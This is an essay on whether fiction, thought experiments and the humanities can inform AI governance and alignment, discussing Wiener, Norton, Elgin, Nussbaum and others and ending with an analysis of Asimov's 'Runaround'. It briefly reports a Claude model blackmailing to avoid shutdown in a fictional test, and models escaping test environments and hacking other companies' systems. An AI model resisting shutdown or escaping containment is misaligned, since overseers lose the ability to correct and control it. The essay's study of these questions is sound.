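# Fiction, Narrative Thought Experiments and the Humanities in AI Governance and Alignment

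## What is being claimed for stories and the humanities

Writers imagined artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone tried to build it, and people who make, study or regulate AI systems still use stories to explain what they hope for or fear. Some novelists, literary scholars, philosophers and AI researchers now argue that decision-makers should use stories more deliberately. They think fiction, and the humanities more broadly (chiefly the study of literature, history and philosophy), can inform decisions about AI in ways that technical measurement can't. Others, including some science fiction writers, think science fiction has already done a fair amount of harm to the debate.

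### From the robot to the monkey's paw

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), taking it from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their masters. The play's robots are workers made of synthetic flesh who rebel and kill every human except one builder. Isaac Asimov later devised the Three Laws of Robotics to rule out that sort of uprising. These rules are built into the robots of "Runaround" (1942) and other stories.

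Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), retold a ghost story in a scientific journal article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In the story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man acquires a talisman that grants wishes and asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation.

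Wiener told the tale for a practical reason. Checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of practice. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they may not know to stop it until the damage is done, so they should make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener argued separately that machines take wishes literally, because it is hard to tell a machine everything one wants. The tale itself is not evidence for that claim.

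### The main terms

The same article gives a short example of a *narrative thought experiment*, an invented situation told as a story to help people work out what would follow from it or how they should judge it. In the example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

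Such experiments can include less detail than that. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked millions of people whether a self-driving car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians, and whether it should spare a group of elderly people or a group of children. *How Science Fiction Can Save Us*, a Nautilus article by the researchers who ran the experiment, reports that people mostly favoured saving more lives and sparing the young, but that preferences varied widely across cultures. The researchers learned about the people answering rather than about self-driving cars, which nobody could buy at the time.

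The writer of a *character-centred* story builds it around what particular people or artificial beings want, notice, misunderstand and choose, whereas the people in those dilemmas have no names or desires. Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*, an example in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI*, follows a scientist from an anarchist planet to a capitalist one. What happens to him shows the reader how systems of government fail.

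*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes humanities research as work that starts from one specific object (a poem, a court transcript, even a language model) and builds up to a wider interpretation. Its example is *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. A scholar analysing it has to read McKay's version of Jamaican dialect, with its elisions and diacritical marks, and to know Caribbean history, American literature and Black studies. The scholar must also understand how the original book was produced and what choices later editors made when they put it online. This work very rarely produces a simple conclusion, which Klein and colleagues regard as a virtue, though officials working to a deadline may not.

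*Capability analysis*, by contrast, means measuring or forecasting which tasks AI systems can do, how reliably and by when. The blog barnoldlaw (2026), in *AI Safety*, quoted a typical result from the second International AI Safety Report, that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer systems have long since passed that mark.

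*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend and to act acceptably. Wiener described how this could fail before the term existed. If officers train a machine on war games whose rules for victory don't match what their country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation. *AI governance* covers the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, such as a law requiring developers to test a model before they release it.

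### How a language model is made

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *The persona selection model* how developers make one. During *pretraining*, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, computer code or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. The training text includes a great deal of fiction, and Elkins (2026), a humanities scholar at Kenyon College, calls AI development dependent on it. To predict such text accurately, the model must produce believable dialogue and psychologically complex characters, so it learns to simulate many characters, which Anthropic calls personas. During *post-training*, the developers adjust how one character, the Assistant, replies to users by promoting knowledgeable and helpful answers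 and suppressing harmful ones. Anthropic's hypothesis is that post-training fills out a character already available from pretraining, without fundamentally changing its nature. The company is confident that this explains an important part of how AI assistants behave. It is less sure how much the hypothesis leaves out, or whether it will stay true as post-training grows, which it did substantially during 2025.

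### Three claims

People who think stories matter for AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One claim, about **knowledge**, is that people can learn something true from an invented story. Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a version of this claim in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Beguš argues that fiction can serve as a public space for experimentation and reflection because it is "not obliged to mirror actual technological developments". The obvious difficulty is that this freedom also lets a writer make events turn out however the plot requires.

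Another claim is that stories **influence** what people think and do. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran a project on this with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Royal Society's *AI narratives* page traces the common picture of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to hundreds of years of stories about humans and machines. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) extends the argument to states, claiming that *sociotechnical imaginaries* of AI risk constrain what governments decide. These imaginaries are publicly shared pictures of a desirable or feared future that a technology will bring about.

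Some AI researchers aim for this effect. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, in a fictional scenario its researchers had set up. A member of the company's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). A result can have this effect on people whether or not it is typical of how the model behaves, so even complete success would neither strengthen nor weaken the knowledge claim.

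The last claim is that stories in a model's **training** text change how the model behaves. Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, compares AI developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in human history and very little else. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), he points to the thousands of stories in which machines turn on their makers, and argues that a model falls back on them in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic now gives much the same explanation for the blackmail, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). If the company is right about personas, the mechanism is at least plausible, because HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is among the characters that a model has learned to simulate. Only experiments on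 models can settle whether stories have this effect.

The Terminator films, about a killer robot, show how stories can influence people without informing them. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear weapons, AI and other large-scale threats. Javorsky told Scientific American that when the institute first started talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The films had certainly influenced journalists, but Javorsky thinks they had also misinformed them by suggesting a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when real systems have no malevolence. Stories can also train a model without influencing or informing people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes improving a model's behaviour with machine-written stories about admirable AIs, which no person had to read, believe or enjoy.

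### Who makes the case and who doubts it

Among the advocates, the scholars have the most specific complaint. Klein and colleagues argue that researchers on generative AI make broad statements about language, culture and values while ignoring the people who specialise in those subjects. They cite a retrospective of a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which classed 11% of the papers as philosophy. No other humanities discipline was prominent enough to get its own category. They are not very reassured by the 11%, because analytic philosophers tend to generalise about human beings much as engineers do, whereas historians and literary scholars start from the particular case. Beguš wants a new discipline, the "artificial humanities", that would combine science with fiction and philosophy.

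Futures groups want hopeful stories from writers. The Future of Life Institute runs a competition in which teams invent worlds with friendly AI, and it has helped to set up a prize for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," says Javorsky. In Liu, Palmer and Erkers (2026), *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, whose programme circulates "more constructive visions of the future", asks the novelists Ken Liu and Ada Palmer what human flourishing would look like. A hopeful story may be no truer than a frightening one, but the organisers of these projects mostly want stories to have influence. Klein and colleagues want them to improve understanding, and the two groups might not commission the same books.

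The best-known doubt comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he complains that more than half the time he introduces the subject of advanced AI, people bring up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest, but a novelist has to choose one sequence of events and fill in the details, down to the colour of the heroine's earrings. He argues that viewers don't believe what they see in a film, but they remember it and reason from it as though it were a historical case, without first asking which possibilities deserve attention.

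Yudkowsky has since faced a similar charge himself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on parables where it should have evidence. In the chapter with the main argument, they count roughly 800 words of fictional dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". This is a fair criticism of the chapter, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since an author may use a parable to illustrate an argument that rests on other grounds. Barnett and colleagues also attack those grounds directly.

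Literary people have doubts of their own, usually about which stories get read and how. Underwood (2021), in *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning*, grants that the genre did a great job with submarines and rockets. But he argues for a better story about machine learning, which he thinks resembles the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, more than it resembles HAL. The historian Jill Lepore, in an interview with Kane (2026), *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, maintains that technology leaders read the genre badly. They do read it, and Nautilus reports that Google's Sergey Brin has named *Snow Crash*, a novel about hackers in an Orwellian Los Angeles, as his inspiration.

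Writers can't do much to prevent misreading. "There's no way to write fiction and guarantee your readers will understand it correctly," the science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the author Charlie Jane Anders (2026) in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. A century earlier, Čapek thought of *R.U.R.* as partly a comedy, with an ending that expressed faith in humanity's survival in some form, and was very disappointed when critics took it for a pessimistic play. An early English version probably contributed to this reading by leaving out most of the last human character's final speech. The risk of misreading makes fiction an unreliable way to move policy in a chosen direction. It is also about the best argument for consulting people trained in interpreting texts.

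In October 2026, Finn's *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* described an urgent public debate about how to govern AI, after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. By then Anthropic had begun training some of its models on stories written for that purpose, so choosing stories was already part of how one company built its product.

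## Philosophical arguments: can an invented story teach us about the real world?

An obvious problem with learning something true from a story is that the author made it up. Huemer (2019), in *Engaging with works of Fiction*, sets out the sceptical view, known as anti-cognitivism, which holds that novels can't give readers any knowledge of the world worth having because their sentences aren't literally true and the author doesn't assert them. On this view, readers may enjoy a novel about a rebellious computer, but it gives them no evidence about how real computers behave.

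This would be a problem for scientists too, because they have learned a good deal from experiments that nobody carried out. Albert Einstein arrived at one of the principles behind general relativity by imagining a physicist in an accelerating box in remote space. Readers may be able to learn from an imaginary computer in the same way, but that depends on how Einstein learned from his imaginary physicist.

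### Arguments in disguise

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, thinks there is no magic in it. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Thinking alone can't produce new facts about the world. It can only rework what the thinker already knows.
2. If the result is to count as knowledge, the reworking must preserve truth, or at least probably preserve it.
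3. The only way Norton knows of doing this is by argument, either deductive (the premises guarantee the conclusion) or inductive (they make it likely).
4. So a thought experiment that teaches anything about the world is an argument, presented as a picture or a story.

The facts all come in through the premises, including premises that readers accept without noticing.

Norton supports this by rewriting famous thought experiments as plain arguments. In 1912 Einstein imagined an observer on a spinning disk who measures it with short rods. In special relativity, a moving rod contracts along its direction of motion. Rods along the radius move sideways and keep their length, while rods around the rim move lengthwise and contract, so it takes more of them to go round. The observer therefore measures a circumference greater than π times the diameter, which means the geometry of the disk isn't Euclidean.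 Each step is either a premise or an inference from earlier steps, and the imaginary disk adds nothing to the argument.

Thought experiments can also go wrong, and Norton collects pairs that contradict each other. In 1919, Joseph Petzold wrote to Einstein with a different picture of the disk, as a nest of rings. Each ring contracts around its circumference but not across its width, so the circumference is less than π times the diameter. Another pair concerns a helicopter rotor. If the rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, the lift is *mv*. A rotor with twice the radius, turning half as fast, moves twice the mass at half the speed, so the lift is still 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. Repeating this step for ever gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still holds the helicopter up. But a rotor that starts at rest has no lift, and doubling its size for ever doesn't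 give it any. On Norton's account, such contradictions arise because at least one of the two arguments has a false premise or a bad inference, and resolving them means finding the error.

Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, adds an argument from reliability. People trust some thought experiments and reject others, so a good one must have some feature that a reader can recognise in the text itself, regardless of who wrote it. Norton concludes that a good thought experiment has a fixed structure that makes it work and some details that anyone can change. Isaac Newton's thought experiment about a spinning bucket of water works equally well with a wooden bucket or a leather one. In principle, one could remove the bucket and keep the argument, though it might be harder to follow.

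Norton restricts his claim to science, but he expects the analysis to apply to other subjects. It works quite well for Wiener's bottle factory. The premises are that the machine pursues the target its owner sets, that the owner wants profit but sets output as the target, that profit depends on sales, and that the machine makes bottles faster than the owner checks on them. It follows that unsold stock can ruin the owner before anyone intervenes. An engineer can check each premise against real machines, and the argument doesn't depend on the product being bottles. A story about AI is only as credible as the premises a reader can extract from it in this way, however well it is written.

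The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler holds that thought experiments expose gaps in our concepts and indicate how to mend them. Norton agrees about the gaps but thinks that arguments expose them too. Russell's paradox, for example, is a plain argument, and it showed that the naive idea of a set is contradictory. But he grants that a contradiction doesn't show which assumption to give up, and that the choice depends largely on how the scientist sets up the argument and on the scientist's interests. Stories about artificial minds often leave the reader with a similar choice. If a robot behaves like a person in every way, a reader can extend the concept of a person to cover it or decide that behaviour isn't what makes something a person.

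### Samples

In *Ejemplos elocuentes*, the Spanish version of her essay "Telling Instances", the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin (2012) rejects the assumption that a picture, a scientific model or a story informs people by mirroring the world. Physicists learn about real gases from the "ideal gas", which doesn't exist, and cartoonists make a point about Winston Churchill by drawing a bulldog.

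Elgin's example is the colour card in a paint shop. The card has countless properties, including its weight, its age and its distance from the Eiffel Tower, but it serves as a sample only of its colour. Elgin calls this relation *exemplification*: a thing exemplifies a property if it has the property and also refers to it. Something must be dusty pink to exemplify dusty pink, whatever anyone declares. In a good sample, the other properties don't distract from the exemplified one. The roof of a crocodile's mouth is a distinctive yellowish pink, but it would be a poor sample of that colour because the danger would distract customers.

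The crocodile example is a fair defence of using invented cases. Real examples of a machine deceiving its makers may be rare, dangerous or obscured by technical detail, but a writer can invent one in which the deception is easy to see. Elgin applied the idea to novels in a later essay, *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014). One of her cases is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a truthful black defendant. The philosopher Miranda Fricker had used the scene to explain testimonial injustice, her term for giving someone's word too little credit out of prejudice. A reader who learns to see this pattern in the novel may recognise it in a real hearing, although the novel provides no evidence of how often it happens.

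Borstner and Todorović, in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reject Elgin's claim that fictions are elaborate thought experiments, partly because they think the analogy with scientific experiments fails. But the idea that a story works like a sample doesn't really depend on that analogy. Its weakness is that novelists don't promise that the world will match the story, whereas a customer can rely on a paint card because the company promises that the tin will match it. Readers need some other reason to think that real cases share the property the story exemplifies. Exemplification therefore explains how a story can teach someone to recognise something, but not how it could show that the thing exists.

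### The details

Norton treats the material of the bucket as irrelevant detail. Martha Nussbaum, the best-known philosophical defender of the novel, thinks that in ethics the details are often the substance. Her argument in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) begins with Aristotle's view that no set of general rules settles in advance what to do in every situation, so a person who wants to act well has to notice what matters in the particular case. Noticing is a partly emotional skill that improves with practice. Novels can train this moral perception because they give readers long practice with particular people, in more detail than a philosopher's example and without the self-interest that clouds readers' view of their own affairs.

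One of her examples is a scene in Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. A father and daughter, both married, have to give each other up for the sake of their marriages without hurting each other. A summary such as "children should let go of their parents considerately" is true of the scene but would not have helped either of them. They succeed through their tone, their timing and how each imagines the other.

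The New Republic notes that, despite Nussbaum's fame, using fiction to make philosophical arguments is neither common nor popular among philosophers. One reason for doubt is that the step about practice is a psychological claim, which nobody can establish by reading James well. The American judge Richard Posner objected that people who have read a lot of great literature don't behave noticeably better than others. Practice can also train the wrong habit, since a reader who has learned from James to look for unspoken motives may look for them in a machine that has none.

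The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt make a similar case for science fiction. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Science Fiction as Philosophy*, considers the principle that in an emergency one should maximise the expected number of lives saved. The principle sounds reasonable until someone asks whether to kill a crying baby whose noise will give away five people in a hideout. He thinks a full story goes further than a short example like this. He defines speculative fiction as fiction about situations beyond normal human experience, and its advantage is that it can separate things that normally go together. In ordinary life, everyone who argues for their rights in a courtroom has a human body. The android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* doesn't, so viewers have to work out whether they cared about the human body or the ability to argue for one's rights.

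*The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) compares the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, with an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. The last human survivors suspect that the enemy is tracking them through one of their own passenger ships, so they destroy it with its 1,345 passengers. The pursuit stops and 47,973 people live. As in the trolley problem, a smaller number die and a larger number are saved, but afterwards the president keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk. Unlike the much shorter trolley problem, the episode has room to raise the question of what people owe to those they have sacrificed, even when the decision was right.

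*Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction, Philosophy, and the Nutritional Content of Maraschino Cherries* (De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel, 2020) is an imaginary conversation in a hotel bar, with all three philosophers as characters. Helen holds that people need stories to think through what a principle implies, though a superhuman genius might not. Eric goes further and argues that the thinking happens in the cases and that the abstract principles are the crutch. For example, Thomas Jefferson's friends could all agree that "all men are created equal" while disagreeing about who should vote and whether anyone could own slaves. Johan maintains that philosophy consists of rational argument and that stories bring in irrelevant details, a position that, according to the text, the real De Smedt doesn't share.

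Johan and Eric disagree less than they seem to. Most people would rightly change their verdict if the baby in the hideout were a barking dog, but they shouldn't change it if the baby just had a different name. Both philosophers could accept this, and so could Norton, since he only asks that the irrelevant details be replaceable. Johan and Eric differ about how many of a story's details matter, a question that probably has no general answer. It can be particularly hard to answer for stories about machines, because people disagree about whether a machine's voice, body or apparent suffering should affect the verdict.

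### True but trivial

Jerome Stolnitz's *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992) is the classic attack on the view that fiction can teach us about the real world. Vidmar (2019), in *Literature and Truth*, quotes it at length and answers each of its objections. Stolnitz asks what truth a reader could take away from *Pride and Prejudice*. One candidate is that pride and prejudice keep two attractive people apart in Regency Hertfordshire, but this only summarizes the plot. Without the setting, the claim becomes that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which hardly anyone needs a novel to learn. The novel can't provide evidence for this claim either, since its characters are invented.

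He also complains that stories don't show how widely their lessons apply. Greek tragedy, for example, leaves open whether arrogance *must* destroy a great man or only *may*, and whether this is true of all great men or a few. He adds that there is no method for reaching artistic truths and no way to confirm them, and that nobody minds when they contradict each other. Vidmar's example is that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind* can sit on the same shelf, while two chemistry textbooks that disagreed so badly would cause a dispute.

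Vidmar first replies that many novelists do research and report what they see, so readers can treat them as witnesses and judge how reliable they are. This is plausible for Jane Austen on the marriage market, but much less so for a novel about superintelligent machines, since its author can't have observed any. Another complaint is that readers could have learned the same things elsewhere. Vidmar answers that this is true of most knowledge. Someone can find out that there is no milk by opening the fridge or by asking a sister, and the information is equally good either way.

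Vidmar addresses how far the lessons apply by suggesting that stories offer hypotheses. *Madame Bovary* gives readers another possible explanation to use when trying to understand somebody, because it describes what a woman in Emma Bovary's situation might do and why, though it doesn't establish that unhappily married women commit adultery. This is a sensible reply, but it concedes much of Stolnitz's point, since someone else has to test the hypotheses. Vidmar also accepts that he is right to urge caution, because literature doesn't meet the standards of reliability that people demand of science.

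Her best reply is that fiction can deepen readers' understanding of things they already know. Readers have to know that murder is wrong to follow *Crime and Punishment* at all, but they come away with a fuller understanding of what that principle involves. Theodore Dreiser's American readers knew that abortion was illegal. In *An American Tragedy*, he showed them that society treated the same act as a crime when the woman was poor and as a mistake when her family had money. This insight isn't trivial, because someone could know the law perfectly well without having noticed it.

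The moral of "The Monkey's Paw", that people should be careful what they wish for, is about as banal as any that Stolnitz mocks. Wiener's use of this moral wasn't banal, but his addition to it came from checkers programs, not from the story.

### From one story to the general case

In *Storylistening* (2022), Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig ask what stories can do for a group that has to make a public decision, rather than what truths individual novels contain. Dillon is a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Craig is a former director of the UK Government Office for Science. They call the expert gathering of evidence from stories *storylistening*, and they have begun trying it out with decision-makers. They assign four functions to stories.

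A story can provide new **points of view**, which affect how people define a problem and whom they consult about it. Ursula K. Le Guin's "Vaster than Empires and More Slow" includes human and alien perspectives. Dillon and Craig prefer it to framing the Earth as a mother or sister, a framing that may distract from the need for legal change.

Stories also help to form **collective identities**. AI researchers, for example, share stories that influence what they work on, which careers they choose and how they think about ethics. An expert can learn about the researchers by studying these stories, even if the stories contain no truth about AI, so the anti-cognitivist's objection doesn't apply to this function.

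**Modelling** is the function closest to Elgin's account. A model keeps some parts of a system and leaves out the rest. Austen's novels model the rules of middle-class social life in early nineteenth-century England and leave out war and colonialism. Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora*, set on a starship that has to recycle everything, explores what kinds of government and behaviour a society without waste might need. Dillon and Craig remark that every scientific model is also a form of fiction, because it represents the world only indirectly. That is true, but climate modellers can test their model by running it on past decades and comparing the result with the records, which nobody can do with *Aurora*.

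Dillon and Craig's remaining function is **anticipation**, which means widening the range of futures that people consider. Two scholars who wrote to the Queen about the 2008 financial crash blamed a failure of "collective imagination", and Dillon and Craig suggest that attention to earlier financial fiction might have helped. They may be right, but the relevant novels are much easier to identify after a crash than before one.

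Dillon and Craig's framework does not depend on empathy. They note that there is surprisingly little evidence for the popular belief that reading stories makes people empathetic and so better behaved. If experiments failed to show this effect, that would cause some difficulty for Nussbaum's framework but not for theirs.

They do need a way to tell a useful story from a merely gripping one, and they call the relevant quality *metonymic legitimacy*. Metonymy means referring to a thing by something associated with it, as when "the Crown" means the monarchy. A story has metonymic legitimacy if its particulars also hold for the general matter that the decision concerns, so it can have this quality for one decision and not for another. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic, said that the film *Contagion* had helped him see the importance of an early vaccine strategy.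 The film's scramble for scarce doses did match the real pandemic. But its fictional virus kills roughly a quarter of the people who catch it, far more than Covid-19 did, and a minister who planned hospital places from the film would have made a serious mistake.

Applying the test takes knowledge of the real system as well as of the story. A literary scholar can explain that the scramble for vaccine drives the plot, but only someone who knows about vaccines can confirm that shortages are likely. This fits Dillon and Craig's view that narrative evidence should challenge other kinds of evidence and be challenged by them. They also warn about what they call charismatic stories. Popular stories about humanoid robots, for instance, draw attention away from AI that has no body and is spread across many connected systems.

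### Stories as predictions

People often do take a story as a forecast, and then its length counts against it. Suppose a story about the future has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

That is about 11%, though a reader who agrees with every step may feel fairly sure of the ending. The chance is already down to 33% after five steps. For the full story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of more than 93%.

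People often find a story more likely when it has more detail, although added detail can never raise its probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* for the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion made the suspension seem more likely by supplying a reason for it, as a story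 does.

The calculation is easy to misuse, however. An ending can be likely even if each story that leads to it is improbable. If thirty different stories each have a 2% chance, no two can both happen, and all of them end in a blackout, then the chance of a blackout is at least 60%. Dividing an event into enough steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail, assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who make such estimates tend to underestimate how much surviving one stage improves the odds at the next, and they forget that there may be other routes to the same result.

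So the arithmetic is a good objection to believing a story as written, whether it ends in disaster or in universal prosperity. But a story can still help people look for a weak point when its details are unlikely, just as a fire drill is useful even if a real fire would probably start in a different room.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, raised a different objection in *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that speculative ethics usually turns a mere possibility into something inevitable. It begins with an "if", such as engineers being able to enhance human minds with some future device, and moves to a "then", in which society faces grave questions of fairness that demand attention now. Nordmann considered this a waste because ethical concern is scarce and developments already under way need it.

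Nordmann's point about the grammar is sound, and many stories about AI depend on this slide. Whether his point about waste holds depends on the date. In 2007 a machine breaking out of its test environment was a speculative "if", but by 2026 it had happened at several companies. Anyone who refused to discuss the matter until then would have had little time to prepare. Nordmann can reasonably ask people who want action on the "then" to give evidence for the "if", which a story doesn't provide.

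### Stories as tests of a concept or a value

This arithmetic doesn't matter when a story is used to test a concept. Susanna Siegel, in The Philosophers' Magazine's *What does philosophy contribute to the study of the mind*, discusses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the scientific facts about colour but has never seen any. Readers have to decide whether she learns something when she first sees red. If she does, then knowing all the scientific facts about colour isn't the same as knowing everything about it. Mary's upbringing is very improbable, but the argument only requires that she be possible. A story about a conscious machine can likewise help people decide what they mean by consciousness, even if no one ever builds such a machine.

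Nordmann's objection mostly doesn't apply to these uses either, because someone who asks whether Data is a person isn't predicting that androids will exist. It does apply once someone concludes that parliament should pass a law on android rights this year.

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imagination, because people recall an answer from a film before they have looked for one. This can spoil a conceptual test as easily as a forecast, so this part of his criticism does apply here. Someone who can only think of artificial minds that have faces and feel resentment will test the concept of a mind on a very unrepresentative sample.

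Some objections are more serious for values than for predictions, because a bad moral judgement can last indefinitely, whereas events eventually refute a bad forecast. Johan, in the hotel bar, cites a study of the trolley problem in which the person to be sacrificed was called either Chip Ellsworth III or Tyrone Payton. Political liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip, and conservatives Tyrone. De Smedt and De Cruz report that even professional philosophers gave different answers depending on the order in which they read several versions of the problem. If a name or the order of reading can change people's judgements of a one-paragraph example, a novelist with three hundred pages has far more opportunities to influence them.

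A writer also decides how everything turns out. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a colony without laws gets along well. When someone is murdered, the victim's friends kill the murderer, but this is seldom necessary. De Smedt and De Cruz value the book for presenting in detail how an anarchist society could function. They also note that the colonists descend from convicts who all started out equal, so the difficult question of what to do about inherited wealth and past injustice hardly comes up. The novel makes it easier to understand what libertarians want, but Heinlein decided that murder would be rare. The dialogue in the bar includes a joke about this, in which Johan disappears in a puff of pink smoke shortly after complaining that a writer can cheat by giving the other side a bad argument or removing it from the story.

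Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and Thought Experiment*, turns these worries into a dilemma. If fiction works through ordinary mental abilities, those abilities can often produce the same insight without it. If fiction contributes something of its own, nothing guarantees that the contribution is reliable. Norton would accept the first option. The obvious reply is Helen's, that stories are still useful to everybody except a perfect reasoner, just as most people need paper for long division. The second option is harder to accept, and anyone who believes that novels provide a special kind of insight needs to explain how to tell when the insight is mistaken.

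De Smedt and De Cruz make a practical suggestion that partly answers this. They advise philosophers to include the details and compare people's reactions to the bare scenario and the full story. Philosophers can also compare reactions to two versions of the story. If readers want to protect an artificial character when it speaks like a child, but switch it off when it speaks like an accountant, the comparison shows that they were responding to its voice. They will still need an argument to establish whether a childlike voice is a good reason to protect a machine.

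## Close reading: what three stories about artificial characters test

Readers can try a similar comparison on a finished story by asking what would change if the artificial character were nothing like a person. Novelists have good reason to make such characters humanlike, because readers need somebody to follow. But anyone who wants to draw a lesson about machines has to know whether that lesson depends on the character's humanlike traits. The test gives quite different results for three well-known stories, from 1942, 2010 and 2021.

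### A robot between two rules

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan go to Mercury to reopen a mine on its sunlit side. The equipment that protects their station from the heat is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells Speedy, an advanced robot, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy hasn't come back. In the two hours that Donovan has tracked him by radio, Speedy has circled the pool four times. When the men get near him, he staggers about and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

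Powell works out the cause from the Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Each law sets up a strong or weak "potential" in the robot's brain. Donovan gave his order casually, so the potential driving Speedy towards the pool is weak. The manufacturer has strengthened self-protection in this model because each robot is "as expensive as a battleship". Carbon monoxide, which corrodes a robot's iron body, is seeping out of the ground by the pool, so the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. At a certain distance the two potentials cancel out.

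A simple model gives that distance. Let the order pull Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *P*. Let the danger push him away with strength *D* at the pool itself, and suppose that this push halves with every mile. At a distance of *r* miles the push is *D*/2ʳ, and Speedy gets stuck where it equals the pull:

P = D/2ʳ, so r = log₂(D/P)

If *D* is four times *P*, Speedy gets stuck two miles out. At one mile the push is twice the pull and drives him back, while at three miles it is half the pull, so he comes forward again. The balance is stable, and it holds anywhere on a circle around the pool because neither force acts sideways. Asimov doesn't give the circle's radius, but Speedy's top speed is about sixty miles an hour, so four circuits in two hours put him less than five miles from the pool. The model doesn't explain why he keeps running instead of standing still.

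The model does explain why the engineers' first remedy fails. They throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, hoping to drive Speedy back to them. Doubling *D* moves the balance point from two miles to three, but the point moves back when the gas drifts away. Powell realises that seven tons of acid wouldn't have been enough. A firmer order would have worked from the start, because Speedy reaches the pool whenever *P* is at least as large as *D*. Instead, Powell has to walk out into the lethal sunlight and call for help, so that the First Law outweighs the other two.

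Both decisions that caused the trouble were reasonable on their own. A manufacturer might well protect an expensive machine, and an engineer has no reason to sound urgent about a routine errand. The problem was their combination, which nobody had tested on Mercury. Robot engineers know a real version of this problem from a steering method that adds an attraction to the goal and a repulsion from obstacles. The robot can get stuck where the two cancel.

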